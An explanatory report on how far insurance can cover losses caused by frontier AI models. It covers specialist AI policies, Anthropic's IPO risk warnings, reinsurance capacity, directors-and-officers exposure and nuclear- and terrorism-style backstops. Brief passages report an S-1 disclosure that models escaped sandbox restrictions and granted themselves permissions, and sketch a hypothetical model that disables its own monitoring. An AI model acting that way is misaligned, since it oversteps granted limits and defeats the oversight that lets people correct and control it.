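Some specialist policies contain conditions that would be particularly awkward for a frontier AI developer. Bloomberg Law, which does not name the insurers, reports that some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems the customer cannot explain. A developer that releases a new model every few months would have to keep declaring them, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose to declare. Developers also cannot fully explain why their models give particular answers, so a strict black-box exclusion could remove nearly all of the cover.

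### What a frontier AI developer can buy

Of the four products, Testudo's is the least suitable for a developer, because Testudo designed it for businesses that deploy generative AI. Munich Re's could cover a few specific promises that a developer makes to its customers. Armilla and AIUC are the most likely to sell to a developer, because Armilla's customers include large technology platforms and AIUC designed its cover for companies that sell AI. AIUC has already sold a policy to one model developer, ElevenLabs, which trains its own voice models but does not build the most capable general-purpose models.

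None of the four appears to have named OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an insured customer. AIUC's Kvist worked at Anthropic, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in AIUC, but neither tie shows that Anthropic bought a policy.

Frontier AI developers can buy some affirmative cover. Insurers sell specialist policies to the largest AI companies, as Hindustan Times reported, and OpenAI has bought cover for emerging AI risks. A broker can negotiate such a policy privately, with wording and limits that no insurer advertises, so outsiders cannot easily tell which insurers provide the cover, on what terms, or how much each contributed.

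Most newer AI policies are for buyers other than frontier developers. From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will sell an AI policy to small and medium-sized American businesses, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy will cover costs such as payments an AI agent sends to the wrong place and runaway charges for using AI. An insurer can pool thousands of these small policies far more easily than the risks of a few frontier developers.

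### A count of advertised cover

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market by comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They gave each of the 1,430 combinations one of four codes.

| Code | Combinations | Share of the 461 with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7 per cent |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5 per cent |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7 per cent |
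| No public position | 969 | Not counted |

Three people coded each combination separately, with language models helping them find and check sources, and settled disagreements by discussion. If an insurer's product page named a danger, such as false answers, they generally coded the cover as affirmative, even though the policy might contain conditions that would defeat a claim. The 243 positions therefore describe what insurers advertise. None of the specialist AI products in the study had published a full record of claims, so Leung and colleagues could not test whether the insurers paid claims.

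The choice of products also raises the affirmative share, because fourteen of the 26 are specialist AI policies or additions to existing policies that advertise AI cover, and only six are exclusions. Weighting the products by sales would probably show much more silent cover, since Aon says more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is silent.

The count gives more weight to covering many threats than to offering a high limit. AIUC has 44 affirmative positions, Armilla 30, Testudo 22 and Munich Re 12, although Munich Re's limit is more than five times Testudo's. Many of the threats also overlap. Leung and colleagues count direct and indirect prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) as two threats, but say that for insurance purposes they nearly always occur together.

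The figures for exclusions are even less reliable. The researchers counted 39 excluded positions for Berkley's absolute exclusion but only three for the Verisk forms, because they included only threats that Verisk's wording plainly captures. They warn that a broad reading of "arising out of" could exclude many more. CG 40 47 could remove most of a developer's general liability cover for AI, a risk that a developer relying on the count might miss.

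Advertised cover also matches actual incidents poorly. In a companion paper, the researchers compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model gets worse as real-world conditions diverge from its training data, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent type of incident. Drift may be under-reported because a company can fix it quietly, but insurers may also prefer to advertise cover for problems they rarely have to pay for.

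The clearest finding is that no publicly marketed product covers losses that accumulate across many insurers' customers when a developer's model fails. Three products may or may not cover a single customer's loss. Private contracts for accumulated losses could exist, but a product meant for the whole market would be hard to sell in secret.

### A forecast of billion-dollar towers by 2030

Trout and colleagues are much more hopeful about the next few years. They argue that insurers could offer businesses affirmative AI cover with towers "reaching the billions" by 2030. They call this achievable rather than likely, and attach demanding conditions.

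Insurers would have to work together on eight things: collecting incident data, modelling catastrophes, setting standards, writing consistent policies, selecting customers, pricing, monitoring customers during the policy, and handling claims. Some depend on others. For example, an insurer cannot price from test results until the industry has agreed on tests worth running. Others would produce public goods, such as a shared incident database that every insurer would like to use but none wants to fund alone. Customers would also have to be willing to pay premiums high enough to give insurers a reliable profit.

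Many of the 37 authors have a stake in the outcome. Four work for AIUC, four for the insurer QBE, three for Aon and one for the insurer Generali. QBE also backs Testudo. One author works at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, both of which would benefit if their customers could get insurance more easily. Others come from universities and research groups with no obvious interest in selling policies. According to the report, only Trout, its lead author, necessarily endorses everything in it.

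A $1 billion tower would take 20 policies at the highest limit that any of the four specialist sellers advertises. The forecast therefore depends less on any one insurer taking on more risk than on many more insurers providing cover, as they did for PG&E's wildfire risk.

There may not be many such towers. Bill Pieroni of the technology company DXC told Insurance Insider that specialist AI insurance could bring in $1 billion of premiums a year by 2029. If insurers charged 2 per cent of the limit, a $1 billion tower would cost $20 million a year, and 50 towers would account for all the premiums he forecasts, even if smaller customers bought nothing. Both forecasts could be right if only a few dozen large businesses bought such towers.

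Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude risks of accumulated loss that they cannot currently insure, such as the failure of an upstream developer's model. This makes the forecast more plausible, because the remaining losses would be largely independent and insurers could pool them. It also makes the towers less useful to developers than their size suggests. Suppose a bank has a $2 billion tower with this exclusion, and its AI agent sends $500 million to the wrong accounts. The insurers would pay if the bank had set up the agent badly, but not if a faulty update from the developer had caused the error. In that case, the bank would have a strong reason to look for a way around the liability cap in its contract and sue the developer.

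## Anthropic's warning to investors about uninsurable harm

Before an American company sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement (S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026, amended it in November and priced the shares at $83 on 18 November. The shares began trading the next day and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The banks managing the sale also received a 30-day option to buy more shares. Using all of it would raise the offering from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

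Anthropic made three separate claims about insurance in the S-1:

- Its existing insurance may not be enough. National Law Review explains that this warning covers lawsuits and regulatory action over misuse by outsiders, the models' own behaviour and their use in high-risk settings. War, terrorism and natural disasters could also exceed Anthropic's insurance for interruptions to its business.
- Insurance for AI risks may not be available on reasonable terms, or at all, because the market is "nascent and evolving".
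- After a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough "capacity or expertise" to cover the harm.

The claim about existing insurance has already come true once, when Anthropic's policies did not cover its whole copyright settlement. The claim about availability fits the low limits that specialist AI insurers advertise. The claim about the whole industry is a prediction, and a more cautious one than some headlines suggested. The International Business Times headline *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* left out the filing's "may" and "potentially".

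### Why companies state risks broadly

The three claims appear among the S-1's risk factors. SEC rules require a company to describe the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

Companies have good legal reasons to warn about too much. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement was materially false or if an omission made it misleading, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company that warns about a disaster that never happens faces no similar penalty. Congress later gave listed companies extra protection for forecasts that come with proper warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings. Courts also apply an older rule of their own that gives companies some protection if their warnings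 were specific enough.

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, said companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's list is still unusually long. An earlier draft of its filing had about 80 pages of risks out of 261, or 31 per cent. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had about 38 out of 277, or 14 per cent, when it listed in June (Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*).

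The State of AI pointed out that Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's senior safety researchers, had publicly described AI outcomes far worse than a financial loss. If Anthropic had played down the danger, investors could have quoted him against the company.

The industry-wide warning is therefore weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, or about what insurers have told Anthropic. But risk factors are more than boilerplate. In *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), a federal appeals court in California held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. According to Bloomberg Law, Anthropic did disclose that models had already been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions, granting themselves permissions they had not been given".

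### How much money insurers have

The claim about the whole industry can be checked against public figures. Reinsurers bear much of the cost of large catastrophes. The rating agency AM Best expects them to have a record $705 billion of capital in 2026, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Reinsurance capital set to hit record $705bn*. Beinsure's *Record Global Reinsurance Capacity Turns Capital into Growth Ahead of 2027* (2026) puts the total at $800 billion. Among ordinary insurers, American property and casualty companies alone hold more than $1 trillion of their own capital.

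The Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025 cost insurers $41 billion, and natural disasters that year cost them $127 billion in total, according to Aon's *Severe Convective Storms Now the Costliest Insured Peril of the 21st Century* (2026). Hurricane Katrina, usually ranked as the most expensive insured event, cost roughly $100 billion in today's money. Reinsurers entered 2026 with record capital despite the fires.

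They also have spare capital. Traditional reinsurers were using 77 per cent of their capital at the end of 2025, down from 85 per cent a year earlier, according to Sabah's *Reasürans 705 milyar $'la tarihi rekora gidiyor*. They had about $540 billion at the time (AM Best's *Best's Market Segment Report*), which left roughly $124 billion that they could use to support new business, return to shareholders or spend on acquisitions. Insurance Business' *Reinsurers enter 2027 renewals with record capital* (2026) predicts that January 2027 will be one of the best times in a decade to buy reinsurance.

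But reinsurers are competing mostly to cover property. The price of some natural-catastrophe reinsurance fell by 20 to 25 per cent in mid-2026, Sabah reports. American liability insurance, the kind a frontier AI developer needs, is less attractive to them. AM Best gave continuing problems with this insurance as one reason for lowering its outlook for reinsurers from positive to stable.

Anthropic's phrase "capacity or expertise" is therefore well chosen. Insurers as a group have enough money to cover a loss of tens of billions of dollars, but they do not know how to price the risk of an AI model causing one, so they have little reason to commit the money.

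### Why one developer cannot draw on the industry's capital

An insurer owes only what its policy promises, however much capital it holds. If an insurer with $50 billion of capital sells a developer a $25 million layer of cover, it will pay at most $25 million after a disaster, plus any defence costs the policy covers on top. The rest of its capital backs its obligations to others.

Capital is also unevenly spread among insurers. *Can insurers pay for the "big one"?*, a study of American property and liability insurers, defines the industry's capacity as the amount it could pay after a loss of a given size. Capacity is greatest if each insurer's losses after reinsurance rise and fall exactly in line with the industry's.

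Suppose ten insurers have $10 billion each, and a disaster causes $50 billion of insured losses. If each insurer covered a tenth of the losses, each would pay $5 billion and survive. If two of them had sold all the policies, those two would run out of money after paying $20 billion, leaving $30 billion of claims unpaid. The other eight would still have $80 billion but no duty to pay those claims.

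At the start of 2026, about $120 billion of reinsurance capital was in insurance-linked securities, through which investors take on insurers' risks directly. Much of this money is tied to specified natural disasters. Catastrophe bonds, one type of these securities, provide only about 0.5 per cent of the cover in the cyber market, according to Trout and colleagues.

The size of the market for a particular risk matters too. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, members of Congress considered making offshore drillers show that they could pay for much larger accidents. Robert Hartwig, who then led an insurance industry group, testified that an offshore company could typically buy at most about $1 billion of liability cover, or perhaps $1.5 billion in some cases. He said insurers "simply cannot provide $10 billion in capacity", according to ProgramBusiness' *hartwig speaks to congressional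 panel*. One reason was that energy insurers worldwide collected no more than $3 billion a year in premiums, so a single $10 billion claim would have used up more than three years' worth.

Hartwig was speaking for insurers, who did not want Congress to demand cover they would not sell, but his figures still give a rough guide to possible limits. The highest limit he mentioned was about half of the energy market's annual premiums. If specialist AI insurance brings in $1 billion a year by 2029, as Bill Pieroni of DXC forecasts, the same ratio would put the top limit at about $500 million. That is much closer to OpenAI's reported $300 million than to the billions developers want. However, the ratio is not fixed, and insurers that also sell other kinds of cover could offer more.

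### Four sizes of loss

Anthropic has enough cash to pay some large claims without insurance. On 30 June it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to figures quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The table compares four losses with that money, reinsurers' capital and $300 million of cover, the most that OpenAI is reported to have. It uses OpenAI's figure because Anthropic's own limits do not appear to be public.

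| Loss | Share that $300 million of cover would pay | Loss as a share of Anthropic's $131.7 billion | Loss as a share of $705 billion of reinsurance capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 30 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| $10 billion | 3 per cent | 8 per cent | 1 per cent |
| $50 billion | 0.6 per cent | 38 per cent | 7 per cent |
| $500 billion | 0.06 per cent | 380 per cent | 71 per cent |

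Anthropic could pay $1 billion without much difficulty. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so $1 billion is less than six days' revenue.

Anthropic could also pay a $10 billion loss, though it would hurt. Insuring against a loss that size would take layered policies totaling about seven times PG&E's wildfire cover. The loss would equal two-thirds of the world's annual cyber insurance premiums.

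A $50 billion loss is harder to judge. BP largely insured itself, and its costs from the Deepwater Horizon spill reached about $65 billion. It survived by selling assets and spreading the payments over many years. Anthropic might do the same, and it has more cash than it did in June. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company raised $79.4 billion before fees by selling about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, while the founders sold the rest. Anthropic also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Added to the June figure, the two sales would bring the total to about $237 billion, ignoring anything Anthropic has earned or spent since.

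Much of this money is meant for computing. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70 billion due within 12 months (Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026)). In a normal year, revenue would cover most of that $70 billion, since it would total about $68 billion at the third-quarter rate. But a disaster that led to $50 billion of claims would probably drive away customers, and Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts. It would have to spend its cash on computing while injured people were seeking compensation.

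No developer could pay for a $500 billion loss. If Anthropic spent the whole $237 billion and its insurers paid $300 million, about $263 billion would remain unpaid. Reinsurers have enough total capital to pay the full loss, but doing so would use more than two-thirds of the money that protects the world's insurers against hurricanes, earthquakes and other losses. Anthropic's warning about the whole industry is convincing for a loss of this size.

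### Where private insurance runs out

Trout and colleagues distinguish catastrophes that private insurers can at least partly cover from "societal-scale" ones that they mostly cannot, but they give different figures for the boundary. They write in their summary that catastrophes reaching the "low tens of billions" would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and that larger ones would be all but uninsurable. They classify losses above $50 billion as societal-scale in their glossary, as a rule of thumb, and elsewhere describe such losses as hundreds of billions of dollars or more. A $35 billion loss could therefore be all but uninsurable under the summary but not under the glossary.

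The difference matters because a $35 billion loss is easier to imagine than a $500 billion one. The smaller loss is about twice what Meta agreed to pay a group of states over social-media harms.

Insurers can pay more than either boundary for other kinds of disaster. The 2025 wildfires cost them more than the low tens of billions, and Katrina cost them about twice the glossary's figure. In both cases, insurers had collected premiums for decades on very many separate buildings and could estimate what each would cost to replace. Trout and colleagues define societal-scale risks by how losses are correlated as well as by their size, and their examples include bioterrorism and the collapse of critical infrastructure. They cite an estimate that direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone were over $10 trillion. That is about 14 times the world's reinsurance capital.

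The boundaries also describe what insurers might be able to bear, not what they have agreed to cover. Nobody is known to have sold a frontier AI developer even $1 billion of AI cover. More willing insurers could make the most difference between $300 million and the low tens of billions.

### Losses beyond a developer's assets

If a developer owes more than it has, it will probably file for bankruptcy. Lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as a data centre, are paid from those assets first. Injured people usually rank below them, alongside bondholders and suppliers, and shareholders come last.

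Anthropic's computing contracts could reduce what victims recover. It has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. If a bankrupt developer abandoned such contracts, the cloud companies could claim damages and would compete with injured people for the same money.

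Suppose a developer has $150 billion left, owes victims $500 billion and owes suppliers and bondholders $250 billion. If all these claims rank equally, each creditor receives 20 cents per dollar owed. Victims get $100 billion and lose $400 billion. Without the other creditors, they would have received all $150 billion.

Victims may not even receive cash. PG&E paid half of its $13.5 billion wildfire settlement in its own shares, so compensation for people who had lost their homes depended partly on the recovery of the company that had caused the fires. Shares in an AI developer might be worth very little after a disaster that turned customers and governments against its main product.

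Other businesses would bear some of the unpaid loss. If a hospital and a developer were both responsible for an injury, California law would generally let the patient collect all of their economic losses, such as medical bills, from the hospital. The hospital could then seek the developer's share, but it would have to claim alongside the developer's other creditors. Victims' health and property insurers would also bear part of the cost, as would the government, which Trout and colleagues call society's "de facto insurer of last resort". They also mention proposals to make other AI developers pay what a bankrupt one cannot.

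A large part of the damage might never become a legal claim. Trout and colleagues estimate that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown. A restaurant that closes because its customers have lost their jobs usually has nobody to sue, so the developer's liability insurance would not help it, even with a higher limit.

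### Directors-and-officers cover after a listing

Going public exposes Anthropic's leaders to many more potential lawsuits. Before November, its investors were mostly large companies, funds and employees. Now anyone can buy its shares, and thousands of shareholders can sue together if the price falls.

A directors-and-officers policy for a listed company usually has three parts. The first pays leaders' legal costs and damages when the company cannot, for example because it is bankrupt. The second repays the company when it covers those costs for them. The third protects the company itself, but generally only against claims over its shares. A private company's policy often covers the company against a wider range of claims, so the company can lose some of that protection when it goes public.

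Damages under section 11 depend mainly on how far the shares fall below the offering price of $83. If all 980 million shares were still held by people entitled to sue, each dollar of that fall would add $980 million to the maximum damages. At $60 a share, the maximum would be $22.5 billion. A $500 million directors-and-officers tower would equal the maximum damages from a fall of just 51 cents.

Actual payments would almost certainly be much smaller. The shares would first have to fall below $83, investors would have to find a material error or omission in the registration statement, and the company could subtract any part of the fall caused by something else. Most such cases settle for a small fraction of the maximum, but a settlement of 5 per cent of $22.5 billion would still be about $1.1 billion.

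Investors can also sue over statements outside the S-1, but they must then prove that the company deliberately or recklessly misled them. According to Anews, chief executive Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would slow the training and release of its models for as long as it needed to be sure they were safe. If a model later caused a disaster and internal messages showed that managers had rushed it, shareholders could cite that promise. Shareholders might also bring a derivative claim, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf. Hunton warns that boards could face such claims if they failed to demand adequate oversight of AI.

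Insurers would look for exclusions, including older ones that Bloomberg Law warns can reach AI claims. If a chatbot contributed to several deaths and its developer's share price fell, a directors-and-officers insurer could argue that the shareholders' lawsuit arose from bodily injury. The company would reply that the shareholders' losses were only financial. The outcome could depend on whether the policy excludes claims "for" bodily injury or the wider group "arising out of" it.

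#### When a company reports its own safety problem

David Sacks suggested that a developer could lose its directors-and-officers cover over an internal safety report made under a voluntary industry agreement on safety controls. According to Hindustan Times, he thought this threat could give the agreement more force.

He did not explain the mechanism in the remarks that the newspaper described, but insurance applications offer a plausible one. It might work like this:

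1. In March, an engineer reports that a new model sometimes disables its own monitoring.
2. In June, the developer applies for a new directors-and-officers policy. The insurer asks whether anyone knows of facts that could lead to a claim, and the developer answers no.
3. In September, the model causes a serious accident. The share price falls and shareholders sue.
4. The insurer obtains the March report, argues that the developer's answer was false, and refuses to pay.

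David Halbreich of Reed Smith told Help Net Security that what a company says about its AI governance in an insurance application can become a warranty, a promise the insurer can later rely on to deny a claim.

The insurer would not automatically win, because a developer may receive hundreds of safety reports a year, few of which point to a likely lawsuit. Many policies also preserve cover for directors who did not know about a problem, even if a colleague did. The developer could avoid the argument by giving the insurer the report in June, but the insurer might then charge more or exclude claims about that model.

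Sacks presents this as a reason for companies to take safety problems seriously, but it could also discourage staff from writing them down. An insurer could reduce that risk by agreeing not to use a report as grounds for denying cover if the developer had shared it and acted on it.

Public warnings can also both help and hurt a developer that makes a claim. An insurer that sells Anthropic a policy after reading the S-1 would struggle to argue later that the company hid its models' tendency to escape restrictions. But a liability insurer might use the same passage to argue that Anthropic expected the harm, since many policies exclude injuries that the customer "expected or intended". That argument looks weak for most claims, because knowing that a model might hurt someone is different from expecting it to hurt a particular person, but it could be stronger if the model repeated a failure that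 Anthropic had already described. Moran reports that a group of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If a court agreed, insurers would have a better reason not to pay.

### OpenAI's unpublished filing

OpenAI has not published anything comparable. Its June application to list its shares is still confidential, and it does not plan to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Business Today reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had delayed the listing to address safety concerns.

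SEC rules will require OpenAI to publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. OpenAI will have the same legal reasons as Anthropic to warn about gaps in its insurance, so a similar warning would reveal little. A stated coverage limit, or a list of what its AI policy excludes, would be much more useful, but companies seldom publish either.

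## Nuclear accidents, terrorism and proposals for an AI backstop

In the 1950s, American electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear power stations because they could not get affordable insurance, according to Trout. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what reactor owners can owe the public after an accident and settles in advance where the money will come from. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed another law to bring back terrorism insurance. Most proposals for a government AI backstop borrow from one or both of these laws.

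### How Price-Anderson pays for a nuclear accident

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that reactor owners must accept liability for all nuclear damages that courts award to the public. After a severe release of radiation, they give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that the owner was careless. In return, the Act caps the owners' liability at the total available from two layers of funding.

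The first layer is ordinary insurance, with each nuclear site required to carry the most liability cover that private insurers will sell, currently $500 million. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers and reinsurers that share the risk, provides the cover. According to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, the average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million a site, which is 0.3 per cent of the limit.

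Reactor owners fund the second layer, but only after an accident. If the damage exceeds $500 million, they share the excess equally, up to about $158 million for each large reactor in the country. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this can raise about $15 billion. A surcharge of up to 5 per cent can bring the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion. The table shows who would pay for three accidents, each at a single reactor.

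| Source of money | $300 million accident | $10 billion accident | $50 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's insurers | $300 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| All reactor owners | Nothing | $9.5 billion ($100 million a reactor) | $15.8 billion ($165.9 million a reactor) |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | Nothing | Nothing | $33.7 billion |

Owners have to pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting their share of the $10 billion accident would take just over four years. Victims might have to wait for some of their compensation.

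Trout and colleagues describe the government as covering a third layer, but the Act doesn't guarantee this for commercial reactors. Congress must consider whether to provide more, but the Act doesn't specify a source of funds. The government has made a firmer promise to the contractors that run its own nuclear sites, covering their liability up to $16.6 billion per accident.

No American accident has gone beyond the first layer. The most expensive was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when $140 million of private cover was available. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs. The pool handled a moderate accident well, but the payments from other reactor owners have never been tested.

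The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. It involved three reactors, and the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, so victims would depend on Congress for almost half of their compensation.

Price-Anderson also makes nuclear risk easier for insurers to control. Because the Act provides separate money for nuclear accidents, all other American property and liability policies exclude them. An insurer in the pool therefore knows how much it could lose, since it will not also have to pay thousands of homeowners near the reactor under their own policies. An AI developer's insurer might have to pay businesses that it also insures and that use the developer's model.

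### Terrorism cover before and after 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. Trout writes that earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars without changing this. The attacks of 11 September caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers paid $32.5 billion. They were the most expensive event in the history of insurance at the time.

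Insurers and reinsurers responded by excluding terrorism or charging far more to cover it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

This affected businesses that had never made a claim, because banks often require borrowers to insure the buildings or aircraft they are financing. Trout (2026) writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that major construction projects and commercial aviation "ground to a halt" as a result. For aviation, at least, this overstates the role of insurance. Insurers gave airlines a week's notice that they would sharply reduce cover for war and terrorism damage to people and property on the ground, but governments provided replacement cover so airlines could keep flying. The American government had also closed US airspace for about two days after the attacks, and many passengers were afraid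 to fly.

Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including lost economic output. Deaths and destroyed property account for about $56 billion of this. They attribute most of the total to fear, which changed how consumers behaved. They also think the withdrawal of insurance made the damage worse, but do not estimate by how much.

### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

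Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, who can decline it, and promises that the government will pay part of the insurers' largest losses. Under the current terms, the payments work like this:

1. The Treasury Secretary certifies that an event was an act of terrorism. The insured losses must exceed $5 million.
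2. The government pays only if the whole industry's insured losses from certified attacks that year exceed a trigger of $200 million.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its premiums in the previous year from the types of insurance in the programme.
4. Above the deductible, the government pays 80 per cent of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20 per cent.
5. The programme stops at $100 billion of insured losses in a year. Beyond that, neither the government nor an insurer that has paid its deductible owes anything more.

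Suppose an attack causes $120 billion of insured losses. The insurers involved have deductibles that total $40 billion, and each has losses above its own deductible.

| Part of the loss | Insurers pay | Government pays | Policyholders bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $40 billion (deductibles) | $40 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Next $60 billion (shared) | $12 billion | $48 billion | Nothing |
| Last $20 billion (above the cap) | Nothing | Nothing | $20 billion |
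| Total | $52 billion | $48 billion | $20 billion |

Insurers pay the government no premium for this protection. After some smaller attacks, the Treasury would have to recover money through a surcharge on commercial policies, but it has never had to do so. Mike Flood, the congressman who sponsored the latest bill to extend the programme, said it had never received a claim (Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*).

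The original Act was meant to last three years, but Congress has repeatedly extended it, and it now runs until the end of 2027. In June 2026, the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend it for another seven years. The House bill would raise the certification threshold from $5 million to $10 million starting in 2029 (ABA Banking Journal, *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). The Senate passed its version by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The two chambers still had to settle differences over thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026).

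Such large majorities suggest that a backstop is hard to remove once businesses rely on it. BOMA International (2026), which represents owners and managers of commercial buildings, says that when the programme lapsed for about two weeks around the start of 2015, some borrowers went into technical default and lenders slowed down. BOMA's members benefit from the programme, but their banks' requirements make the account plausible.

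The Act might already cover some disasters involving AI. If terrorists used a model to plan an attack that blew up a chemical plant, losses under the plant's property policy could qualify. An accidental explosion caused by an AI agent would not qualify, because a certified act must be an attempt to coerce the public or influence the government. The Act also excludes professional liability insurance, which would probably include much of a developer's errors-and-omissions cover.

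### Both designs applied to AI developers

If five frontier AI developers joined a scheme like Price-Anderson, each would have to promise $3 billion to match the roughly $15 billion that reactor owners would contribute, because there are far fewer developers than reactors. After a $10 billion accident, the responsible developer's insurers would pay $500 million and each of the five developers would pay $1.9 billion.

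A scheme like the terrorism programme would pay insurers rather than developers. If insurers were collecting $1 billion a year in AI premiums, as one executive forecasts for 2029, and their deductibles were based only on those premiums, the deductibles would total $200 million. The table shows the result if those insurers had sold the developer either $300 million of cover (OpenAI's reported maximum) or $10 billion, and all shared the loss in proportion to their premiums.

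| Who pays for a $10 billion loss | No scheme, $300 million of cover | Nuclear design | Terrorism design, $300 million of cover | Terrorism design, $10 billion of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $300 million | $500 million | $220 million | $2.16 billion |
| Responsible developer | $9.7 billion | $1.9 billion | $9.7 billion | Nothing |
| Four other developers | Nothing | $7.6 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
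| Government | Nothing | Nothing | $80 million | $7.84 billion |

A backstop modelled on terrorism insurance helps the developer only if it leads insurers to sell higher limits. If it does, the government bears most of the loss, because the deductible is based on premiums, which are low in a small new market.

The existing terrorism programme bases an insurer's deductible on its premiums from many kinds of commercial insurance. An insurer with $5 billion of these premiums has a $1 billion deductible, 20 times the highest limit that specialist AI insurers advertise. A single developer's claim would therefore be too small for the government to pay any of it. But the insurer's losses could pass $1 billion if one faulty model led to claims from thousands of its customers. The terrorism design is better suited to those accumulated losses, and the nuclear design to claims against the developer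 itself.

### Strict, exclusive and capped liability

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a version of the nuclear system for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Lawmakers could define these by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat, or what was harmed, such as a power grid. The proposal has four parts:

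- **Strict liability.** The developer would pay even if it had taken reasonable care. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent these disasters most cheaply, and that the rule would reduce arguments in court.
- **Exclusive liability.** Victims could claim only against the developer, not against the business that used its model or the company that supplied its computers. Insurers would then not have to hold capital for the same disaster under several companies' policies.
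- **A cap.** Without a limit on liability, Trout expects premiums to be prohibitive. He suggests that raising a cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers do less business rather than take more care.
- **Compulsory insurance.** Every developer would have to buy cover, so careful ones could not leave the pool to the careless.

Suppose a model disables a city's water supply and causes $30 billion of damage. Under ordinary law, the victims might spend years arguing over whether the developer, the water company or a hacker was responsible. Under Trout's rule, they would have one defendant and would not need to prove fault. But the water company would have less reason to use the model carefully, unless the developer could recover some of the money from the water company. Trout and colleagues write that exclusive liability usually allows this.

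A $200 billion cap is also far more than insurers could cover. Trout (2025) estimates that even the best-insured companies have no more than $20 billion of cover, spread over several policies. Developers would have to pay most of a $200 billion loss from their own assets, so the cap alone would not guarantee that victims received the money.

Trout has changed his main argument for compulsory insurance since 2024. He first stressed that developers might be unable to pay for a disaster. By 2025 he had concluded, to his surprise, that $20 billion of extra cover would make little difference to most large developers, and that competition and overconfidence were bigger problems. Anthropic's cash has grown since then, which supports that conclusion for a $20 billion loss but not for a $500 billion one.

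### A mutual, catastrophe bonds and a government layer

In 2026, Trout and colleagues sketched a tower for catastrophic losses in which developers, insurers, investors and the government would each take a share. They say working out the details will require another paper.

#### A developers' mutual

A mutual is an insurer that its policyholders own. Frontier AI developers would pay premiums based on their risk and the scale of their business, and the mutual would pay when one of them caused a disaster. Unlike a captive insurer owned by one developer, it would spread the loss among its members, and no single developer would control its board. Trout and colleagues think existing insurers could contribute expertise but not most of the money.

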